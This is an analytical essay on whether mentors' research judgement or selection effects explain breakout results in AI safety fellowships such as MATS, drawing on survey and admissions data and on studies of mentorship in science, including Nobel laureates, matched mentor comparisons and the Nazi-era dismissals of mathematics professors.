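In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023. Seventy-two (46%) replied. Of these, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers, a difference of only about seven people.

Alumni also found it hard to separate their mentors' influence from other people's. One said the most valuable part was absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world, mostly from mentors but also from others. Another described learning about the field as "an osmosis process" through seminars, peers, other people's mentors and parties. If researchers share their judgement this freely, a fellow can benefit from the taste of someone who isn't named on the paper.

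The low response rate makes this figure uncertain. The true share would be about 33% if none of the alumni who didn't reply valued mentorship this highly, and about 87% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who enjoyed the programme or stayed in the field probably had more reason to reply.

MATS also reports that alumni generally found mentors less helpful when they had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. The most valued mentors had more time and experience, and included several safety researchers at leading AI companies. This is some evidence for a mentor effect, because applicants' strength alone doesn't obviously explain why they would rate mentors with more time more highly. But experienced mentors at AI companies may also offer better contacts and resources, which could explain part of the difference. MATS doesn't name the mentors, so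 we can't check whether those with breakout results were among the most valued.

Nanda similarly warns that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, either because they are too busy or because good researchers aren't always patient supervisors. He advises prospective students to ask a supervisor's current students for an honest opinion. If the same is true of fellowships, some mentors with excellent taste may add little because they rarely have time to use it to help their fellows.

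Of the same alumni, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. Most respondents (78%) said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme, but only 8% said MATS had made it much better. A mentor's taste should affect a paper's quality as well as whether it gets written, so the 8% figure counts slightly against taste as the explanation. However, that figure covers the whole programme rather than mentoring alone, and people who think their paper wouldn't have existed without MATS have no other version to compare it with.

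Of the 63 fellows in the Winter 2023–24 cohort, 61 answered the survey. They gave their mentors an average rating of 8.1 out of 10. Mentorship was the most valuable element for 38% of respondents, and at least 31% chose their peers. Another 15 people didn't name a most valuable element. The high response rate makes this survey more reliable than the alumni survey, but fellows answered it before they could know how influential their work would become.

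Fellows' views of their mentors also depend on what they were comparing them with. When asked what they might have done without MATS, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and only 13% mentioned alignment research with one. Others mentioned taking classes or working at a technology company outside alignment. When these fellows call mentorship valuable, they mostly mean that it was better than having no mentor. Their answers don't show whether a famous mentor would have been better than an ordinary one, which we need to know to explain why breakout results cluster.

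Some of the support fellows valued came from people other than mentors. In the same survey, fellows estimated that research managers had helped them accomplish 14% more on average, with a median of 10%. If these estimates are roughly right, good organisation alone makes a noticeable difference.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies from people in cohorts going back to the start of the programme. MATS lists how they thought it had helped them:

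| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills were the most common single answer among alumni, but MATS concludes in its summary that connections and credentials mattered more. That conclusion holds only if we add together the answers about résumés, connections and references. Alumni gave these answers 75 times in total, though some people may have given more than one of them.

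None of the answers isolates the effect of the mentor's research judgement. That judgement could have helped fellows improve their skills, but a mentor's reference depends mainly on the mentor's reputation and good opinion of the fellow. A fellow could therefore benefit greatly from a well-known mentor who contributed no important idea to the project. MATS (2026) also warns that the survey was voluntary and that engaged, successful alumni were more likely to respond, so it recommends treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's benefits.

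### Satisfaction and results

Even an unbiased satisfaction survey would be a poor measure of how much mentors help research output. For example, mentors in Winter 2023–24 estimated that research managers had given them an average of nine extra productive hours over the programme, while fellows estimated 21 for themselves. But when MATS asked how large a grant would be worth as much to them as the service, mentors gave an average of $5,900 and fellows $1,711. Mentors put a much higher value on fewer hours, perhaps because they earn more. A fellow's rating of a mentor may likewise depend on the fellow's circumstances as much as on the mentor's help.

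Mentors' ratings have problems too. In MATS's 2026 analysis, a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' scores for different aspects of their fellows' performance. Mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to score them highly on everything, so we can't use these scores to tell whether a mentor improved a fellow's judgement in particular, rather than their coding or communication.

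Experienced people can also disagree about the same fellow. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* analysed the research plans that fellows write during the programme. Reviewers' scores for the plans correlated with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, where 1 would mean that reviewers and mentors ranked the fellows identically. The scores predicted later publication no better, with correlations of 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04.

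Reviewers and mentors may still have good taste. The reviewers may have cared more about reducing risks from AI, and the mentors more about how well fellows carried out their projects. The last cohort had also had very little time to publish. But a fellow, a mentor and a reviewer who all call a project successful may mean different things, and perhaps none of them can predict its influence.

Publication rates are closer to what we want to measure, though they are still a poor measure of breakout results. Nanda reports that almost all his recent fellows have published at least one conference paper as joint first author. For comparison, MATS found that 75% of fellows in its spring 2024 extension had published results, whether as a paper, a blog post or code. Nanda's fellows seem to publish unusually reliably. That could be because of his supervision, but he also chooses them partly based on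 a two-week research project they complete before admission.

Average satisfaction is least informative if most of a cohort's influence comes from a few people. A member of MATS staff, discussing the Summer 2023 programme, thought it plausible that the top one to five of its 60 fellows accounted for most of the impact. If a mentor's taste had been decisive for five fellows and irrelevant to the rest, only 8% of the cohort would have had any reason to mention it. Even if 38% had named mentorship as the most valuable element, that group could have included none of the five.

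## Application records and the pull of well-known mentors

Before a fellow first meets a mentor, advisers have picked the mentor, the mentor has picked the fellow from many applicants, and the fellow has usually picked the mentor from a long list. Any of these choices could make one stream's papers better than another's, even if every mentor supervised equally well.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

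For Winter 2024–25 (Winter 2025 on the publication lists), 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only about 80 places. To choose mentors, it invited about 30 people to act as advisers, and 12 were available. They mostly rated prospective mentors in their own fields, and the median prospective mentor had ratings from four advisers. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some between 5 and 7 to cover a wider range of research.

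The advisers also recommended how many fellows each mentor should get. For returning mentors, MATS considered ratings from research managers and fellows as well. By its provisional figures, the median fellow that winter would share a mentor with two others, up from one the summer before.

If the advisers judged well, the selected mentors were more alike than the 87 who applied, so comparing them would understate how much a fellow's mentor matters. If the advisers instead favoured already well-known researchers, a reputation would bring a mentor more places as well as more applicants. A commenter on MATS's account of the process wanted it to name the advisers, because knowing only what kind of organisation they work for doesn't help anyone assess their judgement.

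### How applicants choose mentors

Applicants currently rank the streams they want to join, and mentors rank the applicants they want to work with. MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer.

The most detailed figures come from a website of analyses dated 10 May 2026. The site has no named author, and MATS does not seem to have publicly confirmed that it produced the analyses. They are very probably MATS's own work, since they use mentors' ratings of individual fellows and some details match other accounts. For example, the site lists an offer rate of 5.7% for Summer 2026 applicants, and MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4–7%.

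According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for Summer 2026. A first screen removed about a tenth of them, and 804 reached review by individual streams. Of these, 189 were on at least one stream's list of people it wanted, and 126 received offers.

Applicants' preferences clearly influenced where they ended up. In MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 37% of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined their first-choice stream, and 61% joined one of their top three. A mentor whom many strong applicants rank first can therefore expect to get some of the best.

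Some mentors also have far more applicants than others. One MATS stream had 178 applicants that summer, while two security streams had 142 combined, according to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. In SPAR, the programme where Arditi and Obeso began their work on refusal, the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends choosing less competitive projects. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, by an applicant who blogs as yeedrag (2025), tells readers not to pick only famous mentors, which suggests that some applicants do.

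Less famous mentors do see strong applicants. For Summer 2026, MATS had a language model grade applications, and for empirical research it combined the grades into a central score weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that people with higher scores tended to apply to more streams (a correlation of 0.43). But each person can join only one stream, so a well-known mentor has an advantage when several mentors want the same applicant.

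### The effect of a larger pool

A large pool of applicants can make a mentor's fellows look much better even if the mentor does nothing for them. Suppose two mentors each choose eight fellows, one from 1,000 applicants and the other from 50. Ability is normally distributed, with the same average in both pools. Application scores correlate with ability at 0.5, and both mentors choose the highest scorers.

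The average ability of the people chosen, measured in standard deviations above the average applicant, is then

*r* × *i*,

where *r* is the correlation between score and ability and *i* is the average score of those chosen.

| | Well-known mentor | Less-known mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share accepted | 0.8% | 16% |
| Average score of the eight | 2.74 | 1.52 |
| Average ability of the eight | 1.37 | 0.76 |
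| Chance that each is in the top 1% by ability | about 14% | about 4% |

The well-known mentor's fellows are about 0.6 standard deviations more able on average, since 0.5 × (2.74 − 1.52) ≈ 0.6. The well-known mentor can also expect about one fellow from the top 1% in every group of eight, while the other mentor can expect about one in every three groups. If breakout results depend mostly on exceptional fellows, those results would cluster under the well-known mentor even if the mentoring were the same.

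The assumption that both pools are equally able may be wrong in either direction. If a famous mentor attracts people who are already 0.3 standard deviations more able, the gap grows to 0.9. If a famous mentor mostly attracts applicants with little chance and this lowers the pool's average by 0.6, the gap disappears.

The well-known mentor gains little from becoming more famous. Doubling the pool from 500 to 1,000 applicants raises the average ability of the eight fellows by only about 0.12, while improving the correlation between score and ability from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it by 0.27. But better judgement of applicants can't easily make up for a small pool. The mentor with 50 applicants would need a correlation of 0.9 to find fellows as able as the well-known mentor's.

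We don't know whether famous mentors are better judges of applicants. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares how 25 streams ranked the people they wanted with those people's central scores. The correlations range from −0.60 for Arthur Conmy's stream to +0.88 for Roger Grosse's, but this spread is no evidence that mentors look for different things or that some see something others miss. Most streams ranked fewer than ten people, so the correlations would vary widely by chance. If every stream had ranked its list without regard to the central score, we would expect the correlations to have a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the actual figure is about 0.42.

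Differences between research areas are easier to see. Interpretability streams favoured applicants with strong mathematics and research skills, while streams on AI control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. The same applicant can therefore be near the top of one pool and unremarkable in another.

### Testing taste before mentoring begins

Nanda's stream has its own admissions process, which opens before the others. Applicants spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 of them enter a five-week online trial phase, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight continue to the 12-week main programme, chosen largely on how they did in the sprint. Nanda's Winter 2026 call for applications gives these numbers, and *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025)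 gives the same ones for the following round.

Nanda says he looks for good taste in these applications, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. His eight fellows have therefore shown some taste before he supervises their main project. When one of them later notices an important anomaly, that may be partly due to skill the fellow already had.

Nanda reports that five of his eight fellows in Summer 2025 had minimal experience of interpretability. He says some of them had helped to explain emergent misalignment by halfway through the programme. This would be good evidence for a mentor effect if these newcomers had not already done well in both the application task and the sprint. Their unremarkable records on paper don't show that their ability was unremarkable.

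A trial phase can also find better fellows than a large pool alone. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the first task correlates with ability at 0.5, as before, but the mentor keeps 32 people instead of eight. If sprint results correlate with ability at 0.6 among those 32, the eight with the best results will average about 1.8 standard deviations above the average applicant in ability. Choosing eight from the first task alone would give 1.4. But the trial also teaches participants how to do research, so Nanda may be selecting partly for how quickly they learn from it.

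Other streams now test taste too. In Summer 2026, 393 applicants for empirical research took a test about a fictional research direction. Of those who exceeded expectations, 47% appeared on at least one stream's list, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen applicant listed by a stream had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen applicant who wasn't listed. A coin toss would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

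The test's AUC was about the same as the central score's, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.03), so they probably measure different things. However, the streams seem to have known the test results and may simply have used them. Mentors had not yet rated that cohort's fellows when the analysis was done, so the analysis can't show whether people with high taste scores did better research.

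A fellow who joined OpenAI's stream in autumn 2026 describes a similar test in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. It asked applicants to come up with hypotheses and prioritise follow-ups. The fellow then had a 25-minute interview, also aimed mainly at taste, which included presenting a paper received the day before.

### What application records predict

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* checks whether information from fellows' applications predicts how mentors later rated them. For Winter 2025, the model used education, a coding test and three counts of relevant skills. For the next two cohorts, it added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

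| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 57 | 8% | none |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26% | 12% |

According to the site's summary, application data explain at most about 25% of the variation, but its table gives 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts. The last column above applies a standard adjustment for the number of predictors. The site does not report this adjustment. The adjustment is needed because adding predictors always improves a model's fit, even if they are meaningless. On average, *k* meaningless predictors would explain *k* / (*n* − 1) of the variation among *n* fellows. For Winter 2025 that is 5/56, or about 9%, which is slightly more than the real predictors explained.

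All three adjusted figures are below 25%, but they are still rough. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives smaller samples for the first two cohorts, 37 and 58 fellows, and doesn't explain the difference.

Application data seem better at predicting who will publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for four cohorts, from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026. An AUC of 0.75 means that three times out of four, the model would score a fellow who later published higher than one who didn't.

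But the analysis tested each model on the same fellows used to fit it, so the results are probably optimistic, according to the analysis itself. They may be very optimistic. By a rough calculation, five meaningless predictors fitted to the 42 fellows from Summer 2024 would give an AUC of about 0.70, compared with the reported 0.72, and nine fitted to the 87 fellows from Winter 2026 would give about 0.75, the same as the reported figure. A fairer test would fit the model to some cohorts and use it to predict outcomes in another.

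The models for the first three cohorts also seem to leave out fellows who continued to the extension, whom the site lists separately. If so, the Summer 2025 model includes only 21 fellows and omits 75. Only a fellow's earlier publication record stands out as a predictor, and it made the largest contribution in the last two cohorts. People who have published before are plausibly more likely to publish again, but this is little help in predicting who will produce a breakout result.

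### Why the rest is not a mentor effect

Even if application data explain only a quarter of the variation in fellows' ratings, mentors do not necessarily account for the other three quarters. The analysis suggests that much of it comes from the fit between fellow and mentor and the choice of project. That may be right, but several other factors also contribute.

An application doesn't capture every ability. For example, a form may not show how a person reacts when an experiment fails for the third time. Mentors learn things from interviews and work tests that the model doesn't include, so selection could be much more accurate than these figures imply.

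The ratings are also noisy. If half of the variation in ratings came from mentors' moods and standards, even a perfect measure of fellows' ability could explain at most the other half. Mentors may judge fellows against others they have supervised, so a mentor with excellent fellows might give a 7 to someone another mentor would have given a 9. These differences could hide a real mentor effect or make one appear where none exists.

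Luck affects both admission and performance. The fellow who joined OpenAI's stream had applied to eight others, all of which rejected them, as did Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship. Once admitted, a fellow may get a project that works in the second week or one that could never have worked.

Finally, we see ratings only for people who got in. Suppose an application score correlates with ability at 0.5 among all applicants, and so explains 25% of the variation in ability. If MATS accepts the top 5.7% by that score, everyone who gets in will have a similar score. Among them, the correlation falls to about 0.21, and the score explains less than 5% of the variation. A score that barely predicts which fellows are most able can therefore still have been very useful for choosing them.

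This may be what happened with the coding test. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. MATS concludes that the test should count for less. But applicants who got in despite poor coding scores probably had other strengths that made up for them, and that alone could remove the correlation among fellows, even if coding ability helps.

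If stronger applicants tend to join better mentors, some of what their applications seem to predict is due to the mentors rather than to selection. To separate the two effects, an analyst would need to compare fellows with similar applications and different mentors, using an outcome other than the mentor's own rating.

### Applicants who narrowly missed a place

Some MATS streams come close to providing that comparison. The Anthropic stream admits fellows before matching them with mentors. According to MATS, fellows hear project pitches, spend about a week trying some out and then submit their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. Because these mentors share one pool of applicants, their fame at the application stage is less likely to explain differences between their fellows' results. But a famous mentor's pitch may still attract the strongest fellows, which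 would bias the comparison.

Nanda's trial phase is more promising because some participants narrowly miss a place. In Summer 2025, five people who went no further than the trial found other mentors in the same cohort. Conmy now interviews sprint participants whom Nanda can't take. These people passed the same first test as Nanda's fellows and did the same kind of sprint project. Comparing participants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one would therefore be a good test of the selection explanation.

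We also want to know whether other mentors had access to equally strong people without the trial. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at 23 of Nanda's trainees who went through the central process for Summer 2026. Eight of the 14 who did not pass the central stage still appeared on a stream's list, as did five of the nine who passed, which is almost the same proportion. Nanda seems to value people whom the central score would reject.

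This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the 14 who succeeded did so through Nanda's own process, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* The figures therefore partly reflect Nanda agreeing with his earlier choices. There is also a problem with the numbers, since the analysis describes the 14 as clearly below the cut-off but gives the cut-off as 0.00 and their average score as 2.12.

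Comparing near misses with the fellows Nanda accepted would understate his effect on those fellows, because some near misses also benefited from his taste. He helped eight to ten people who didn't get past the trial in Summer 2025 to write papers based on their sprint projects.

It would also take a long time. Detecting a doubling of citations would require about 64 people in each group, as with fellows who changed mentors. If each round supplied four people who were narrowly accepted and four who were narrowly rejected but found another mentor, reaching that number would take 16 rounds. MATS could shorten the wait by asking other popular mentors to record whom they almost accepted, and by following those people's papers too.

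## Studies of mentorship across science

Fellowship records are too small for researchers to detect any but the largest mentor effects. Records of doctoral training are much longer, and researchers have used them to follow tens of thousands of mentors and students. Selection is a problem here too, because good students seek out good mentors, but some studies avoid this problem by using events that neither the student nor the mentor chose.

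### What Nobel laureates learned from their mentors

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman tracked the careers of American Nobel laureates for *Scientific Elite* (1977) and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Of the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning research in the United States by 1972, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdocs or junior collaborators.

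The laureates told Zuckerman that they valued seeing how their mentors thought and worked, and that they absorbed their mentors' high standards. The facts they learned mattered least. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Robert Merton reports from the same interviews that laureates put great weight on finding important problems. They regarded judging which problems are important as a kind of taste, and typically said they had developed it during their training.

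This testimony strongly supports the idea that mentors pass on taste in Olah's sense. But the laureates were explaining their own success, often decades later, and Zuckerman did not interview people who had the same mentors but achieved little.

Zuckerman also found a great deal of selection. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* (Chariker, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that most of the laureates had chosen their mentors carefully and later chose their students just as carefully. Usually neither person had yet won a Nobel Prize, so the students weren't simply choosing mentors for their fame. Zuckerman called this "bilateral associative selection" (Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, *Social stratification in science*). A student who can pick out a future laureate already has some of the judgement that the laureate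 is supposed to teach.

Chariker and colleagues tested whether laureates cluster more than expected by chance. They took an academic family tree of 57,831 scientists, including 402 laureates, and counted the laureates among each person's academic relatives. They compared the results with 1,000 copies of the tree in which they assigned the prizes at random. The real laureates had more laureates among their academic ancestors, students and wider academic family than other scientists did. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain the clustering, but selection and mentoring would both produce it.

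Large family trees can also make scientists look more closely connected than they are. *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* (Hoel, 2024) cites an analysis that places 702 of 736 laureates in a single academic lineage. In Chariker and colleagues' data, the fifteenth-century physician Michele Savonarola has 13,620 academic descendants, of whom 73 (about 0.5%) won Nobel Prizes, slightly less than the 0.7% for the whole tree. The chemist Robert Woodward, who won the prize in 1965, has 213 recorded students and students' students, one of whom became a laureate. At the average rate, we would expect one or two.

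### Comparing mentors with similar records

A better comparison would use mentors who looked equally good when their students chose them. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried this with records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who didn't, but whose careers were similar up to the year of the prize on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank.

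Ma and colleagues argue that mentors with equal reputations should attract equally talented students. If the future prizewinners' students still do better, the likely reason is an ability their mentors already had but that did not yet show in the mentors' records. The table shows how much more likely these students were to succeed than other mentors' students. The last column is calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

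| Student's later achievement | Before adjustment | After adjustment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Joins the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Achieves both and is in the top 25% of the field by citations | 5.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The adjusted figures could be too low because Ma and colleagues adjust for the student's own citations. If good mentors help students do more influential research, the adjustment removes part of the mentors' effect.

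The figures could also be too high. A student who has talked to several possible supervisors may easily recognize a future prizewinner's ability that publication records don't show. Zuckerman's laureates seem to have done so. If the best students choose mentors this way, matching mentors by their public records won't remove the selection effect.

Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups of students were alike. Both groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and a sample with Mensa IQ data showed no difference. The students of future prizewinners started more slowly, averaging 28 citations a year in roughly the first decade after graduation, compared with 37 for the other group, and pulled ahead only after that. This counts somewhat against selection, since we would expect stronger students to lead from the start.

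It is also a reason to be cautious about citation counts for fellowship papers, which cover three years at most. If fellows develop in the same way, early citations could make the wrong mentors look better.

Prizes are a questionable measure of success because winners can nominate their former students. Ma and colleagues repeated the unadjusted comparison with students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, and found that these students were 5.7 times as likely to win one themselves. Their mentors had not yet won the prize when they graduated, so it can't have helped them at that point, but a mentor can still recommend someone who graduated long ago.

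Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and coauthored only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues conclude that mentors pass on unwritten skills, such as choosing problems, framing questions, answering reviewers and presenting results, which students can apply to new problems. These skills are close to Nanda's broad definition of taste, plus some skill at publishing. However, Ma and colleagues didn't measure any of them.

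Career length may also explain part of the link between independence and success. Someone who leaves research soon after a doctorate will have written most of their papers with their mentor, on their mentor's topics. People with longer careers have more time both to win prizes and to move on to other topics.

*Mentorship, memory, and honor*, a 2026 article on the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, presents Ma and colleagues' figures as scientific proof that mentorship influences careers. The figures are good evidence of this, but they come from a matched comparison, which can't prove it because students may choose mentors for reasons the records don't show.

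### Learning from more than one mentor

Several fellows with breakout results had worked with other mentors before. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined whether such combinations of mentors help. It covered 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had each trained under one mentor as a doctoral student and another as a postdoc. About 60% never went on to supervise a doctoral student or postdoc, so the study did not count them as continuing in academia.

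Liénard and colleagues measured how similar two people's research was by comparing the words in the abstracts of papers the two had not written together. Trainees were more likely to continue in academia if their two mentors did dissimilar research and their own work resembled both mentors' work. Liénard and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of combining ideas from different fields.

The evidence for combining ideas is weaker after controlling for other factors. Having dissimilar mentors still helped, as did doing work similar to the postdoctoral mentor's, but similarity to the doctoral mentor no longer clearly affected the odds of continuing. Some of the benefit may come from knowing people in two fields and so hearing about more jobs.

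A trainee's odds of continuing in academia were also 8.9% higher for each additional person their postdoctoral mentor trained per decade. Liénard and colleagues checked whether this was because successful trainees move from less to more prolific mentors, and found no sign of it. But prolific mentors may still choose better trainees from the start.

Liénard and colleagues found that similarity to a mentor helps, while Ma and colleagues found that it hurts. The results are compatible because Liénard and colleagues looked at papers from before the end of training and at who stayed in academia, while Ma and colleagues looked at whole careers and at who won prizes. It may be best to stay close to a mentor's research during training and move away from it later. This would fit the fellowship projects, where most breakout results with known origins extended a line of work that a more senior researcher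 had begun.

Mentors may also teach people how to publish. In leading multidisciplinary journals, scientists rarely appear as senior author unless they have already published in the same journal as a junior author. Researchers call this the chaperone effect, and it is stronger in medicine and biology than in the natural sciences. In high-impact journals, papers by senior authors with this experience have more impact on average than papers by newcomers to the role.

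A fellow whose senior author has published many conference papers could benefit in the same way, by learning which results reviewers find convincing and how to present them. This might make the fellow's paper more influential without making its question better. A senior author's well-known name could also help, but less at the main machine-learning conferences, which hide authors' names from reviewers.

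### A retracted study of co-authors

In November 2020, *Nature Communications* published a much larger study, which inferred who had mentored whom from co-authorship. The journal retracted it the following month. AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2019) describe the method in an earlier version, *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations*. They treated the first seven years after a scientist's first paper as junior years. They counted a senior scientist as a junior scientist's mentor if the two published together and had the same discipline and US affiliation. This gave them 2.5 million pairs.

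The study measured mentor quality by mentors' average citations per year before the collaboration. It then counted the citations that each paper the junior scientists later wrote without these mentors had received after five years. Among otherwise similar junior scientists, those with more highly cited mentors received up to 36% more citations.

The most controversial result suggested that women who stay in science might have more impact if they had male mentors, and the paper drew criticism almost immediately (Retraction Watch, *Nature Communications retracts much-criticized paper on mentorship*, 2020). Three independent experts then reviewed the paper for the journal. According to *Retraction Note* (AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan, 2020), they agreed with critics that co-authorship does not show mentorship, and pointed out that nobody had validated the measure of mentors' quality.

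The authors agreed to the retraction but still believe their findings hold for co-authorship between junior and senior researchers. The journal's editors said they would never retract a paper just because its conclusions caused discomfort, and that this paper's conclusions turned out not to be supported.

The first criticism applies less to counting fellowship papers by senior author, because this method credits one person per paper instead of every experienced co-author. For Summer 2023, we can also check that person against MATS's list of mentors. AlShebli and colleagues excluded papers with more than 20 authors, a rule that would have removed the two most-cited papers credited to Hendrycks.

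But the senior-author rule is still sometimes wrong, as with the paper whose last author, Riechers, was the fellow. Random errors make mentors look more alike. If a fifth of the papers credited to each of two mentors really belonged to the other, the difference between their averages would shrink by 40%. Other errors could exaggerate the differences, for example if the best-known person on a project tends to be listed last even when someone else did the mentoring.

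The second criticism applies fully, because citations are no better validated as a measure of mentoring in fellowships than in universities. The fellowship counts are even worse than the retracted study in one respect, because they consist almost entirely of papers written with mentors. AlShebli and colleagues looked only at papers that junior scientists wrote without their mentors, and Ma and colleagues also excluded citations to joint papers. In the fellowship counts, a mentor who wrote most of a paper would look the same as one who taught the fellow to write it. Tracking the papers that fellows later write without their mentors would help distinguish the two kinds of mentor.

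### Professors whom the Nazis dismissed

Matching can account only for differences that someone has recorded. When a university suddenly loses mentors, a researcher can instead compare its students before and after the loss. As with fellows who changed mentors, the students' ability cancels out. Subtracting the change at universities that lost nobody then removes anything that affected all students at the time, leaving the effect of the loss. Unlike matching, this method doesn't require students at different universities to be equally able, but it does require their ability to stay the same at each university or change equally everywhere.

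*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) applied this idea to mathematics in Nazi Germany. In 1933 and 1934, the government dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, mostly because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry. The dismissed professors were on average much more productive than those who stayed, and had produced 47% of the profession's citation-weighted output. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors and Berlin five of its 13, while some departments lost none.

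Waldinger followed all 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations and used the Nazi government's dismissals of professors to estimate how a change in quality affected students.

| Student's outcome | Average | Effect of a one-standard-deviation better department |
|---|---|---|
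| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The effects are more than half the average in every row. The disruption of losing staff is unlikely to be the only cause. In some departments, the dismissed professors had been less productive than their colleagues, so their dismissal raised average quality. Waldinger also accounted for changes in the number of students per professor.

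Selection could still affect the results if students changed university. Even those who graduated in 1938 had entered university around 1930 on average, before the dismissals. But German students of the time changed university about once on average, and the best may have been the quickest to leave a department that had lost its leading professors. The data also include only people who finished their doctorates. Leaving out Jewish students, who faced growing persecution, did not change Waldinger's results.

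The larger problem is that Waldinger measured whole departments, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of supervisors. A student in Göttingen lost lecturers, examiners and seminar speakers, and may also have lost a supervisor. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the dismissals did the most harm to the careers of students whose own supervisors were highly cited, which suggests that supervisors in particular mattered.

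Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, come closer to measuring individual mentors. They used the arrival and departure of professors in a leading physics graduate programme to estimate how much advisers differ in their effect on students. An adviser who was one standard deviation better raised the growth in a student's research achievement by 0.54 standard deviations. But professors don't leave at random. Some may leave because their group is struggling, so ordinary turnover is weaker evidence of an adviser's effect than the dismissals are.

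### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) examined an even more abrupt loss, the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active in research and died at an average age of 57. The study followed 5,267 of their co-authors at US medical schools and compared them with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died.

After a star scientist died, their co-authors' output fell by 5–8%, with each paper weighted by the standing of its journal. The fall became clear after three or four years, with no sign of recovery. Co-authors also published fewer papers than expected on work that didn't involve the star, so the loss went beyond the joint papers they could no longer write.

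Azoulay and colleagues tried to find out what the co-authors had lost. The deaths did no more harm when the star had recently sat on a panel that awards government grants, which suggests that stars did not mainly help people get money. Nor did co-authors suffer significantly more if the star had been unusually well connected. But those who worked on the topics most similar to the star's had a further fall of more than 10%. There was also weaker evidence of a larger fall after the deaths of highly cited stars, and no such evidence for highly funded ones. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

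They are cautious about this conclusion, since a star might also have helped co-authors in ways they couldn't measure, such as by influencing journal editors. A source of ideas could be someone with excellent taste in problems or someone who knows a great deal and answers questions, and the loss would look much the same in either case.

Azoulay and colleagues say they measured effects on other established scientists, not the effects of mentorship. Only about 8% of the co-authors had trained under the star. Those former trainees did not seem to suffer more than other co-authors, but the estimate is too rough to rule out an additional fall of about 8%. They had also finished training, so the study can't show what happens to someone who loses a mentor halfway through a first project.

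Beginners may depend more on the people around them. *Peer Effects in Science*, which also uses the Nazi dismissals, finds that the quality of a local department mattered a great deal for doctoral students but had no effect on professors' productivity. It suggests this is because students had not yet built a network outside their university. This supports a mentor effect for newcomers such as fellows, but also makes it more likely that contacts are part of the explanation.

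Dismissals and deaths are well suited to removing selection effects because they take a mentor away for reasons unrelated to the student. But they isolate the effect of taste poorly, since a student whose professor fled Germany lost that person's judgement, feedback, knowledge and help in finding a job at the same time.

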